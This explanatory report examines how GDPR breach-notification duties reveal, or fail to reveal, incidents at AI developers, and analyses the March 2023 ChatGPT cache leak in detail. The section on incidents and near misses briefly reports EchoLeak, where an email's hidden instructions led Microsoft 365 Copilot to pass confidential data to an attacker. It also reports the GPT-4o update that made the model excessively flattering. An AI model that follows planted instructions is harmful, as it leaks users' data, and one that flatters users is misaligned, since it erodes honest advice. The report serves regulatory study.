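# Personal-data breach notification as a source of information about incidents at AI developers

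## What is a breach notification, and what could it reveal about an AI company?

A breach notification is a report that an organisation sends to a regulator after a security failure has exposed, altered or destroyed information about people. The duty to send one comes from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which governs how organisations collect, store and use personal information and has applied since May 2018. The protection it gives is meant to be "technologically neutral", so it has no separate rules for artificial intelligence, and a company that runs a chatbot must follow the same rules as a bank or a hospital.

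The GDPR also binds many companies based outside the EU. It covers any organisation with an establishment in the EU, and any organisation elsewhere that offers goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not those people pay. A free chatbot with servers in California therefore comes under the GDPR once its operator aims the service at people in the EU. Listing prices in euros or offering a Polish version through which people can place orders may be enough to show this aim, but being accessible from the EU is not enough alone.

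The GDPR's duty to report breaches was new to many organisations. The 1995 directive it replaced contained no such duty, although telecoms providers already had one and a few countries, including the Netherlands, had gone further. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's data-protection regulators agree common guidance, explains the duty's purpose in *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). A regulator that hears of a breach can advise or order the organisation to warn the people affected, so that they can protect themselves. The duty was not designed to show how AI systems fail. Any information it produces about AI developers is a by-product of a privacy law and is limited by that law's definitions.

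### Personal data and who answers for them

Personal data are "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", meaning a living human rather than a company. A chatbot service holds a lot of such information. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists names, dates of birth, login credentials, payment details, users' prompts, the files, images and audio they upload, and the internet address of each device. Some of this information concerns people who have never used the service, for example when a user uploads a phone's address book or pastes a colleague's medical note into a prompt.

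Information can be personal data under the EU's GDPR even if it doesn't include a name. The test is whether someone could identify the person, directly or indirectly, by any means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time and the technology available. If a company replaces the user's name on a chat log with a code number and keeps the key in another database, the log is still personal data. It may still be personal data after the company destroys the key, if the conversation mentions the user's employer, village and illness. The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous information, such as a count of how many questions about tax a chatbot answered last week. It also doesn't cover information about companies or dead people.

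The EU has been reviewing this definition in its negotiations over the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws. If the definition of personal data were narrower, fewer events would count as breaches. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition.

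Under the GDPR, the duty to notify falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor, which handles personal data on a controller's behalf, must tell the controller about any breach. An AI developer can be either, depending on who the customer is. For people in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) who use ChatGPT under a personal account, the controller is OpenAI Ireland Limited, in Dublin. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), the contract for business customers, makes OpenAI a processor. If an insurer builds a claims assistant on OpenAI's models, the insurer is normally the controller of what its policyholders type. OpenAI has promised to inform the insurer "without undue delay" after becoming aware of a breach, and the insurer must then decide whether it has to tell a regulator. One fault in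 OpenAI's systems could therefore produce a report from OpenAI about its own users and separate reports from its business customers.

The regulator is a supervisory authority, an independent public body that a member state sets up to enforce the GDPR. Italy's is the Garante and Ireland's is the Data Protection Commission (DPC). More than one authority can be "concerned" with the same chatbot. Under the GDPR, an authority is concerned if the company has an establishment in its country, if the company's use of data substantially affects people who live there, or if someone has complained to it. When a user in Milan complains to the Garante about a chatbot whose European company is based in Dublin, both the Garante and the DPC are concerned. The EDPB exists partly to help such authorities apply the GDPR consistently. A chatbot company that is unsure whether an overnight outage counts as a breach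 can consult the EDPB's guidelines and expect regulators in different member states to start from the same text.

### The three forms of breach

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal-data breach as "a breach of security" that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to it. The definition requires both a security failure and a resulting effect on personal data, but it doesn't require an attacker. The EDPB counts a company's internal mistakes as security incidents if they breach security principles, so a careless software update can cause a breach.

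The guidelines sort breaches into three forms, which correspond to the three properties that information security traditionally protects.

| Form | What happens to the data | Example from a chatbot service |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidentiality | Someone sees or receives them without authority | A stranger opens another user's conversation |
| Loss of integrity | Someone or something alters them without authority or by accident | A faulty update writes one user's saved details into another user's profile |
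| Loss of availability | The organisation or the user loses access to them, or they no longer exist | A failed migration wipes stored conversations and no backup exists |

By a data breach, most people mean a loss of confidentiality, such as the one in March 2023 when some ChatGPT users could see titles from other people's chat histories. A loss of availability is harder to recognise as a breach. The EDPB's examples include a lost decryption key, and a power failure or deliberate flood of traffic that puts personal data out of reach. One event can take several forms at once. An intruder who copies a database of conversations and then encrypts the only original causes a loss of both confidentiality and availability.

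Many security failures are not personal-data breaches, which the EDPB treats as one type of security incident. For example, if an intruder copies a developer's training software and the files contain nothing about any identifiable person, the developer has a serious security problem but not a personal-data breach.

An event can meet the definition of a breach without harming anyone, though the likely risk to people affects who must be notified. The EDPB's *Personal data breaches* (2025), a short guide for organisations, gives the example of an insurance agent who found that a faulty spreadsheet let him see details of about two dozen customers who were not his. He reported it at once and confirmed in writing that he had deleted the file. According to the EDPB, the company need not notify anyone, but it must still enter the event in its breach register, the internal record that the GDPR requires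 of every personal-data breach.

### Incidents and near misses at AI developers

An AI developer incident occurs when the systems, models or safeguards of a company that builds AI models fail in a way that causes or could have caused harm. If no harm results, the incident is a near miss. An incident need not involve personal data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts two well-known failures from 2025. In April, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it excessively flattering. In May, a change to the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Both were AI developer incidents, but according to the companies' accounts, neither involved the loss, alteration or disclosure of anyone's data.

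There is no settled definition of an AI incident, and the main disagreement is over whether to include near misses. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Perset and Aranda (2024) reserve "incident" for events that led to actual harm. They call events that could plausibly have led to harm, including near misses, "hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes both harm and near harm. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find the same disagreement across laws and databases and list it among the field's unsolved problems. The broader definition suits a study of what disclosure laws reveal, because people can learn much of the same information from near misses as from accidents, with less harm. Aviation and healthcare collect near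 misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does so for AI.

Only some near misses count as personal-data breaches under the GDPR. The insurance agent's spreadsheet was legally a breach, although in ordinary terms it was a near miss. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, allowed an attacker to send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant pass confidential information to the attacker without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. If a company fixes such a flaw before anyone has used it to reach real people's data, it has had a serious near miss but has no breach to record.

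Another difference is between safety and security. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, treats safety as protecting outsiders from the AI system, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. The GDPR's definition of a breach begins with "a breach of security", although its notion of security is wider, since it includes accidents. If a model gives dangerous advice while every server and password works as intended, that is a safety failure, and a rule about security breaches is poorly suited to detecting it.

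### How an incident becomes known, and to whom

A developer's records of its own failures stay private unless the company publishes them, someone leaks them, or a law requires disclosure. Public incident databases depend heavily on publication and leaks. According to Ezell and colleagues, they contain only what people have reported publicly or submitted voluntarily, and two of the largest, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, draw on news articles. The developer keeps the logs, system documentation and records of changes that could explain a failure, and has little incentive to share them. Even for EchoLeak, which Microsoft acknowledged, the public advisories left out the details that would show why the assistant followed the hidden instructions.

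*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as its cause and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's scope. Dramatic failures of consumer products in English-speaking countries pass these filters most easily. A legal duty to notify mainly affects the reporting stage, by requiring a company to report what it could otherwise choose not to. It does much less for detection, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Yan and colleagues (2025), whose figures Sidhu and colleagues cite, studied incidents in generative-AI cloud services and found that people, not automated monitors, had raised 38.3 per cent of them.

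Compulsory disclosure also leaves open who receives the information. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the choice of recipient as one of the basic decisions in any reporting system, alongside the policy goal, the kinds of incident and what happens after a report arrives. A law can require disclosure to a regulator, the people affected or the public, and the GDPR treats these audiences very differently.

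Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires the controller to report a breach to the regulator, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. In the strict sense, "breach notification" means this report to the regulator. The regulator can ask questions, open an investigation and impose penalties, so it may learn far more than the company first reported.

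The people affected receive a separate message, which the GDPR calls a communication, only if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. They need to know which of their data leaked and what to do about it. A user whose card details leaked can call the bank but has little use for an account of the software fault that caused the leak, so the company can tell the user what they need to know without describing the fault.

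The scheme does not entitle the public to notification, including researchers, journalists and rival developers who might be running the same faulty software. Article 34, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Security of processing and breach notification*, provides for a public announcement where contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort, but the announcement replaces letters and emails and is still meant for the people affected. Those who receive a warning are free to forward it to a newspaper, but when a company notifies only the regulator, the people affected have no warning to forward.

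How much this law reveals about incidents at AI developers, and to whom, depends on what share of those incidents involve a breach of personal data and how widely those breaches become known after a company reports them.

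## When must a developer report a breach, to whom, and what must it say?

Under the GDPR, a company that discovers a breach must first decide on its own whether the GDPR applies, how much risk the breach creates for people, and which authority to tell. In a hypothetical case, a developer runs a chatbot with users in many countries and keeps recent conversations in a cache, a temporary store that lets the service load them faster. After a faulty update, the cache shows 3,000 conversations, each from a different user, to people who did not write them. This is a personal-data breach even without an attacker, because strangers have seen personal data without authorization.

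### Whose data the GDPR covers

Under Article 3(1), the GDPR covers any use of personal data in the context of an EU establishment's activities, wherever the servers and users are. If a company in Dublin is the controller for every user of the chatbot worldwide, the GDPR covers all 3,000 conversations, including those of users in Brazil.

If the developer has offices only in California, Article 3(2) applies instead, because the developer offers its service to people in the EU. Monitoring their behaviour in the EU would also be enough. If 400 of the 3,000 users are in the EU, the developer has GDPR duties towards those 400. Nationality makes no difference, so the GDPR protects a Canadian student in Lyon but not a French citizen who lives in Toronto and uses the service there. A company covered by Article 3(2) must normally appoint a representative in a member state whom regulators and users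 can contact.

### When the 72 hours start

The controller must notify "without undue delay", and 72 hours is the outer limit. A company that has the facts after one day should not wait until the third. The 72 hours include weekends and public holidays, but a 1971 EU regulation on time limits requires any period of two days or more to include at least two working days.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of the breach, which may be long after the fault occurred. The GDPR does not define awareness. According to the EDPB, a controller is aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may first briefly investigate whether a breach has happened, and the reporting period does not run during that time.

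In the invented case, a user complains on Monday evening that their chat history looks odd. This could have many explanations, so the developer may investigate before the 72-hour period starts. On Tuesday morning, its engineers reproduce the fault and see a stranger's conversation. The developer is now aware of the breach and has until Friday morning to report it. If the user had attached a screenshot of someone else's conversation on Monday, the developer would have had clear evidence, and the 72 hours would have started then. The EDPB gives a similar example, in which an outsider who has received a customer's data by mistake tells the company and supplies proof.

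This test could benefit a company that doesn't look for breaches. But the EDPB says a controller must investigate promptly after a first alert, and that the separate duty to keep data secure, in Article 32, includes being able to detect breaches. A regulator can therefore penalise a developer for poor monitoring, though a cache fault with no obvious symptoms may still go unnoticed for months.

A company that misses the deadline must still notify and give reasons for the delay. The EDPB accepts some delay when a company has several similar breaches in a short time. For example, if the same cache fault exposes the same kind of data on several days, the developer may investigate the whole series and send one combined notification.

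The timing changes when the developer is a processor. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 conversations come from policyholders of an insurer that built its claims assistant on the developer's service. The insurer is the controller for those 600. Article 33(2), as reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 33 GDPR*, requires the developer to notify the insurer "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in hours. The developer must report even breaches that seem harmless, because assessing the risk is the controller's job.

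In the EDPB's view, the insurer becomes aware of the breach when the developer informs it, and the insurer's 72 hours start then. If the developer takes five days to inform the insurer, the regulator may hear about the 600 policyholders eight days after the developer confirmed the fault, even though the insurer met its deadline. The developer may have broken Article 33(2) by waiting so long. A processor must also help the controller meet its duties, so in practice the developer must supply the facts the insurer needs for its notification. If the fault affects forty business customers, the developer must inform all forty.

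### How the company assesses the risk

The controller assesses the risk itself, and its assessment determines whom it must tell about the breach. If a risk is unlikely, the controller only has to record the breach in its breach register. If there is a risk, it must also notify the supervisory authority, and if the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected.

By default, a company must notify the supervisory authority of a breach. Thomas Helbing's legal guide, *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*, explains that there is an exception when a risk is unlikely. A company that cannot tell whether a risk is unlikely therefore cannot rely on this exception, and the EDPB advises it to notify.

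"Risk" here means possible harm to people, not to the company's reputation or share price. The EDPB's examples of harm include loss of control over personal data, discrimination, identity theft, fraud and financial loss. A company has to consider how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. The factors include how sensitive the data are, who received them, how easily the people affected could be identified, and whether they include children or other especially vulnerable people. The number of people affected also matters, but a breach can create a high risk for a single person.

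The same cache fault can fall at any level, depending on what the conversations contain.

| What the cache exposes | Level of risk | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 test dialogues that staff invented, with no real people in them | None, because there are no personal data | Nothing under the GDPR |
| 3,000 real conversations in strongly encrypted form, with the key still secret | Unlikely | Record the breach in the register |
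| 3,000 readable conversations about recipes, homework and travel, with users' names and email addresses | Risk | Record it and notify the authority |
| 3,000 readable conversations about illnesses, debts and affairs, with users' names and email addresses | High risk | Record it, notify the authority and inform the people affected |

The breach in the second row stays at the lowest level only while the encryption key stays secret. If the developer later finds that the key has leaked, it must assess the breach again and may have to notify. In the third row, a stranger could use a name, an address and some holiday plans to write a convincing fraudulent email, so the developer could hardly call a risk unlikely. The harm in the fourth row could be lasting, because revealing someone's diagnosis to a stranger can't be undone.

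Real conversations would rarely be so easy to sort. A company can see at once what has leaked from a database of card numbers because the columns are labelled, but a chatbot's users type whatever they like. Of 3,000 conversations, perhaps 2,900 would be harmless and 100 deeply private. To find those 100, the developer would have to search the conversations, which means processing sensitive data again. It would have to inform the 100 people at high risk, while its notification to the regulator would have to describe the whole breach. Some of the 100 conversations might also reveal the illness of a colleague or relative who has no account and whose address the developer does not know.

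A communication under Article 34 has no 72-hour limit, but the company must send it without undue delay. It must describe the breach in clear and plain language, name a contact, explain the likely consequences and say what the company has done or plans to do in response. Under Article 34(3), the company does not have to send it if, for example, encryption or a similar measure has made the data unreadable, or the company has since acted so that the high risk is no longer likely to arise. If the exposed conversations contained passwords for the chatbot and the company reset them all before anyone could use them, it might not need to write to those users.

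Under Article 34(4), a supervisory authority can override the company's assessment and order it to inform the people affected if the authority considers the risk high. But the authority must first know about the breach, and the company's own assessment normally determines whether the authority finds out.

### What the notification contains

Article 33(3) sets the minimum content of a notification. In the cache case, the developer would have to provide:

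- a description of the breach, including where possible the kinds and approximate numbers of people and records concerned (about 3,000 users and 3,000 conversations)
- the name and contact details of its data protection officer, the person who oversees its compliance with the GDPR, or of another contact
- the likely consequences, such as embarrassment or fraudulent emails
- the measures it has taken or proposes to take, such as switching off the cache and deleting the misplaced copies

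These items reveal little about why the system failed. A developer could describe the breach as a software error that showed conversations to the wrong users, and a regulator might find that sufficient. Article 33(3) does not expressly require the developer to identify the faulty component, explain why testing missed it or say whether other companies run the same software. The regulator can request these details, but it has to think to ask for them.

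A developer will rarely know everything after 72 hours, so Article 33(4) allows it to provide information in phases "without undue further delay". On Friday, the developer in the example might report that the fault affected about 3,000 users and that it is still examining its server logs. If it finds a week later that the fault affected 3,400, it corrects the figure. If it finds that the exposed accounts were all test accounts, it can tell the authority that there was no breach. The EDPB has said that there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach, so a company has good reason to report early.

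National authorities have their own notification forms, so the detail they request can differ. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, a security vendor's summary, reports that the EDPB adopted a common template on 10 June 2026 and consulted on it until 5 August. For incidents at AI developers, the questions on this form may matter more than the deadline. For example, a compulsory field for the technical cause would produce information that Article 33(3) does not clearly require.

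### The breach register and the fines

Under Article 33(5), each entry in the breach register must cover the facts of the breach, its effects and the remedial action. The EDPB expects the entry to cover the cause too, and recommends that a company record its reasons for not notifying so that it can defend the decision later. The register may therefore contain a better explanation of a failure than the notification does, and it includes less serious breaches that are never reported to a regulator, such as the encrypted conversations in the example.

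The company keeps the register, and no one receives a copy automatically. The register's legal purpose is to let the supervisory authority check that the company has complied with Article 33. Under Article 58, the authority can order a company to provide any information it needs for its work, and can get access to the company's premises and equipment. An authority that inspected a chatbot company's register could compare the breaches the company reported with those it didn't. It could also see whether a component that failed in a high-risk breach had already failed in several low-risk ones. But the authority must choose to inspect the register, and it has little reason to do so if the company has never reported a breach.

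A company that fails to notify the authority, inform the people affected or keep the register risks a fine under Article 83(4) of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €10 million for a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, and €400 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* points out that failing to notify and failing to secure the data are separate infringements, and that an authority can penalise both. An authority could therefore fine a company for poor security even if it reported the breach on time, or for not reporting a breach that it could not have prevented.

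Companies have mixed incentives to report a breach. A notification may prompt an investigation of the company's security, and possibly of much else. But under Article 83(2), authorities setting a fine must consider how they learned of the infringement and whether the company reported it. Silence is safest when a company expects that no outsider will find out. The cache fault would be hard to keep secret, because up to 3,000 strangers have seen the evidence and any of them could post a screenshot.

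### Which authority receives the notification

A breach at a chatbot company usually affects people in many member states. Under the one-stop-shop rule in Article 56, a company with its main establishment in an EU country deals mainly with that country's supervisory authority, known as its lead authority. If the developer in the example has its main establishment in Dublin, it sends one notification to the DPC, even if the 3,000 users live in twenty member states. The EDPB asks the company to say in the notification which other countries the breach affects, and the DPC then cooperates with their authorities. The company may also inform other authorities directly.

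The EDPB took the view in its Opinion 04/2024 that the one-stop-shop applies only if the company's central administration in the EU decides why and how to use the personal data and has the power to carry out those decisions. If managers in San Francisco make all the decisions and the Dublin office sells subscriptions, the one-stop-shop does not apply. A company that is unsure which authority leads should at least notify the authority of the country where the breach took place. These distinctions later mattered to OpenAI, because the Garante disputed that the Irish authority was competent for the ChatGPT breach of March 2023.

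A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority. Until 2022, guidelines from the EDPB's predecessor, which the EDPB endorsed in May 2018, recommended that such companies notify the authority in the country of their EU representative. *Guidelines 9/2022* dropped this advice. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Version 2 of Guidelines on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, having a representative does not bring a company into the one-stop-shop, and the company must notify the authority in every country where affected people live. If the Californian developer's 400 EU users live in eighteen member states, it must notify authorities in all eighteen within the same 72 hours, possibly on different forms and in different languages.

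The change affected only paragraph 73 of the guidelines, but *EDPB Adopts Updated Guidelines on Personal Data Breach Notifications*, by the compliance vendor Clym, says it "caused quite the stir". The change places the most paperwork on companies without an EU office, some of which are small. It also means that more regulators hear of a breach directly, rather than through a regulator in another country.

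The EDPB adopted version 2.0 of the guidelines on 28 March 2023, eight days after the ChatGPT breach of 20 March. The new rule was already in version 1.0, adopted on 10 October 2022, although datenrecht.ch's *EDSA*, a Swiss legal commentary, attributes it to version 2.0. The EDPB had invited comments on the paragraph containing the rule until 29 November 2022. On the day of the breach, the EDPB had therefore proposed replacing its old recommendation for companies outside the EU, but the replacement was not yet final. The GDPR articles that determine which authority is competent did not change during this time, and the guidelines can interpret those articles but cannot amend them.

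### The proposal to raise the threshold

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 33 as part of the Digital Omnibus. Companies would have to notify the authority only if a breach was likely to create a high risk, the threshold that now applies to informing the people affected. The deadline would rise from 72 to 96 hours. Companies would submit notifications through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA would have to pilot and test the platform before it opened (LexBlog, 2025). Until then, companies would continue to notify the supervisory authority, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

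The main argument for the proposal is that companies have to report the same event too many times. A bank whose chatbot supplier is attacked may have to report it under the GDPR, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity and DORA, a regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms. A European Parliament summary describes the aim of the entry point as "report once, share many" and cites an initial estimate of at least €1 billion in savings a year. That figure covers the entire proposal, including its provisions on cookies and data sharing, not just the breach rules. According to the Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the higher threshold is meant to focus notifications on more serious incidents. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) records the Commission's statement that it does not intend to weaken people's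 protection.

In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, supported the higher threshold and the longer deadline. They expected these changes to save companies work without reducing protection for individuals. Their support carries some weight because supervisory authorities receive the notifications and know how many lead to any action. The two bodies did oppose the Commission's narrower definition of personal data.

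Others doubted that the changes would achieve much. King & Spalding, a law firm that assessed each part of the proposal, rated the breach rules "Good (but was this necessary?)". Hickman, a lawyer quoted in White & Case (2026), welcomed the single entry point but expected it to have limited effect, because one incident can trigger duties under several EU laws and the entry point would not cover them all. Hickman added that a company that files a notification may still face proceedings in several member states over the same facts.

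Civil-society groups have attacked the package more broadly. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that trade unions, consumer organisations and many other groups called it the greatest setback for digital fundamental rights. Much of their criticism concerns the use of personal data to train AI and the definition of personal data. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, defends a broad definition because companies can identify people by drawing inferences and linking datasets.

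The threshold is the most important part of the proposal for learning about failures at AI developers. In the cache example, the developer would no longer have to tell a regulator about the breach of 3,000 conversations about recipes and homework. It would still have to record the breach in its register, but the authority would have to ask to see the record. If a developer wrongly classed a high risk as moderate, the authority could not easily correct the mistake, because it would not have heard of the breach. The proposal would also narrow the gap between what regulators and users know. At present, a developer can notify the authority of a moderate-risk breach without informing any user. If both duties began at high risk, the people affected would also know about most breaches that a company reported to the authority.

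The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that the Council accepted the higher reporting threshold and the 96-hour deadline but wanted a reporting entry point in each member state instead of a single EU-wide one.

| | GDPR in force | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Council's position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
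| When to notify the authority | Unless a risk is unlikely | If a high risk is likely | If a high risk is likely |
| Deadline after awareness | 72 hours | 96 hours | 96 hours |
| Where to send the notification | Supervisory authority | Single EU entry point | National entry point |

The Council was due to vote in June but removed the vote from its agenda after Germany and seven other member states asked for more time, as AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes. It agreed its final position in October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The objections that Cornelißen and Rudl attribute to Germany concern trade secrets, cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not the breach threshold. The Commission and the Council agree on the 96-hour deadline and the high-risk threshold, so both changes look likely to survive unless the European Parliament opposes them.

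The Parliament has not yet taken a position. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal and had a draft report in June 2026 and further amendments in July. Rudl expected a position in February 2027. However, *Digital Omnibus*, an article dated 7 December 2026 by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament's negotiations have paused because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, is split. Talks between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission can begin only once the Parliament has a position, so the EU will miss the end-of-2026 target set by its heads of government.

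None of this has changed the duty to report. The changes to the GDPR are still a proposal, although a separate part of the package, which postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act, took effect in July 2026. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) stresses that the Council's vote changed no rights or obligations. In December 2026, a developer whose cache exposes 3,000 readable conversations about recipes must still report the breach within 72 hours.

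## What went wrong at ChatGPT in March 2023, and who was told?

On Monday 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users found the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. Some posted screenshots on Reddit and Twitter, and OpenAI took the service offline. According to the BBC's *ChatGPT bug leaked users' conversation histories*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the error "significant" and said the company felt "awful". OpenAI later found that the same fault might have exposed some subscribers' payment details. It notified the Irish authority, the DPC, within the GDPR's 72-hour limit, but did not notify the Italian authority, the Garante.

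### How users received other people's data

OpenAI explained the fault in a public post on 24 March. The company kept copies of user information in a cache run by a program called Redis. Its servers communicated with Redis through redis-py, an open-source library that many other companies use. The library kept a pool of open connections. When a request finished, its connection went back to the pool, where a different user's request could use it next.

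Requests and responses on each connection behaved like two queues, and the server assumed that the next response in the queue belonged to its latest request. In a simplified case with two users, Anna and Ben, the fault worked like this:

1. Anna opens her chat history, and the server asks Redis for it.
2. The server cancels the request after sending it but before reading the response.
3. The connection returns to the pool with Anna's response still to be read.
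4. Ben opens his chat history, and his request gets the same connection.
5. The server reads the first response it finds, which is Anna's, and shows her chat titles to Ben.

Most of these mix-ups caused an error message, and the user had to try again. Ben saw Anna's data only if the leftover response contained the type of data his own request was for. If the server had requested Ben's list of chat titles, it could accept Anna's list instead, but it would normally reject her list if it had requested something else.

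At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March (9 a.m. in Rome), OpenAI changed its server in a way that accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests. Cancellations at the wrong moment had been rare until then, but now every connection had a small chance of returning the wrong data. The language model was not involved, and any website that used the same library in the same way could have had the same breach.

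Three days earlier, a programmer had already described the flaw in *Off by 1* (drago-balto, 2023), a public post on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. The post included a short program that reproduced the flaw. The program stored the words "foo" and "bar", requested "foo", cancelled that request, then requested "bar" and received "foo". Every later request on the connection also received the response to the one before it, so a single cancellation could misdirect a series of responses.

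OpenAI later told the Garante that the bug had been previously unknown. OpenAI's staff may not have known about it, since they could easily have missed a three-day-old report, but other users of the library could already read the report. When someone asked on 24 March whether this was the bug that had affected ChatGPT, drago-balto confirmed that it was.

OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch and added a check that cached data belong to the user who requested them. It said the bug had appeared only in the part of the library that handles clusters of Redis servers, and was now fixed. However, drago-balto showed in *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open, in unsafe state* that the new version, 4.5.3, protected only some kinds of request. Other companies that had installed that version could still mix up their users' data, and the maintainers had to prepare another fix.

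### The Garante's different account of the cause

The Garante gives another explanation in *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which it fined OpenAI. It attributes the breach to a configuration problem in OpenAI's systems for distributing users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers across its servers. Errors in a few lines of code duplicated some pairs of prompts and answers and sent them to other users' queues. The decision's findings on the breach do not mention Redis or an open-source library, although an earlier passage records that OpenAI had blamed such a library. The Garante redacted the words identifying what supervised the queues from the published text.

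Both accounts involve load-sharing, queues and misdirected responses, so the Garante may have been describing the same fault in other words. But OpenAI said the flaw was in a shared library and that its own mistake was a server change that triggered the flaw often, whereas the Garante said the faulty code was part of OpenAI's systems.

The independent evidence favours OpenAI's account. The GitHub report predates the breach, and the program posted with it reproduces the flaw. South Korea's privacy regulator, which held technical review meetings with experts, also traced the leak to a bug in open-source caching software.

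A flaw in redis-py, unlike an error in OpenAI's own code, concerns everyone who has installed the library. A developer who relied on the Garante's findings would not know to check for redis-py.

### What leaked, and how many people it affected

The fault exposed two groups of data, and OpenAI published an estimate for only one of them.

| Data | Where another user could see them | People potentially affected |
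|---|---|---|
| Titles of conversations | In the other user's chat history | No published figure |
| Possibly the first message of a new conversation | In the other user's chat history, if both were active at around the same time | No published figure |
| Card type and last four digits | In subscription emails that went to the wrong people | Within the 1.2% of subscribers described below |
| Name, email address, payment address, card type, last four digits and expiry date | On the "Manage my subscription" page | Within the 1.2% of subscribers described below |

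OpenAI said that payment details might have been visible for 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the seven-week-old paid version, who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March. Full card numbers did not leak. OpenAI believed that the number of people whose details a stranger had seen was "extremely low", because someone had to open a misdirected email or visit the subscription page during those nine hours. It added that the email and page errors might both have occurred before 20 March, but it had not confirmed any case.

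OpenAI did not say how many subscribers were active, so readers could not convert the percentage into a number of people. According to national figures that came out later, payment details might have been visible for 440 people in Italy and 687 in South Korea, a total of 1,127.

The exposure of conversations is harder to measure because the Garante and OpenAI described it differently. The Garante concluded that the incident had affected only a small percentage of paying users, but OpenAI's post did not limit the exposure of chat titles to subscribers. OpenAI wrote that strangers could see titles and possibly first messages, whereas the Garante wrote that some users' chats had been visible together with their registration details. Those details matter because a title is much more sensitive if the user's name appears beside it.

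### Who learned what, and when

The dates come mainly from OpenAI's post and the Garante's decision. Times are Pacific.

| Date in 2023 | What happened | Who received information |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March, 1 a.m. | OpenAI changes its server and the exposure begins | No one |
| 20 March, 7:50 a.m. | A user reports that ChatGPT is behaving oddly | OpenAI |
| From 20 March | Users post screenshots of other people's chat titles | The public and the press |
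| 23 March | OpenAI notifies the DPC, with a breakdown by country | The DPC |
| 24 March | OpenAI publishes its post and emails users | The public and the people potentially affected |
| 30 March | The Garante restricts ChatGPT in Italy | OpenAI |
| 4 April | The Garante asks OpenAI about the breach and other matters | OpenAI |
| 13 April | The DPC asks OpenAI about the breach | OpenAI |
| 27 April | OpenAI answers the DPC | The DPC |
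| 19 May | OpenAI answers the Garante's questions of 4 April | The Garante |

The exposure had lasted almost seven hours when the user's report reached OpenAI. The Garante's decision mentions no earlier internal alarm, and OpenAI later said it had improved its logging to identify such mix-ups. OpenAI had to combine several data sources to work out which users the fault had affected.

Only the DPC received a notification. OpenAI was about to set up an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, as its only establishment in the EU, and it formally created the company a few days after learning of the breach. It told the Garante it had assumed in good faith that the DPC would inform other authorities, including the Garante. The Garante replied that OpenAI had no EU establishment on 20 March and should have notified the authority of every member state where the breach affected people.

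OpenAI would have had to prepare those notifications with a small staff. At a hearing in April 2024, it told the Garante that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and that many data-protection authorities had sent it questions within a very short time.

OpenAI considered the emails and the post of 24 March voluntary, because it had rated the risk to users as low and so did not think that Article 34 required it to contact them. When the Garante opened formal proceedings, it suggested that OpenAI had implicitly admitted a high risk by writing to users. That reasoning could discourage companies from warning people when they are unsure whether the law requires it. If OpenAI had done only what it believed the GDPR required, it would have told only the DPC. Users' screenshots would still have revealed the leak of chat titles, but the people whose payment details were at risk might not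 have found out.

### Italy's temporary restriction

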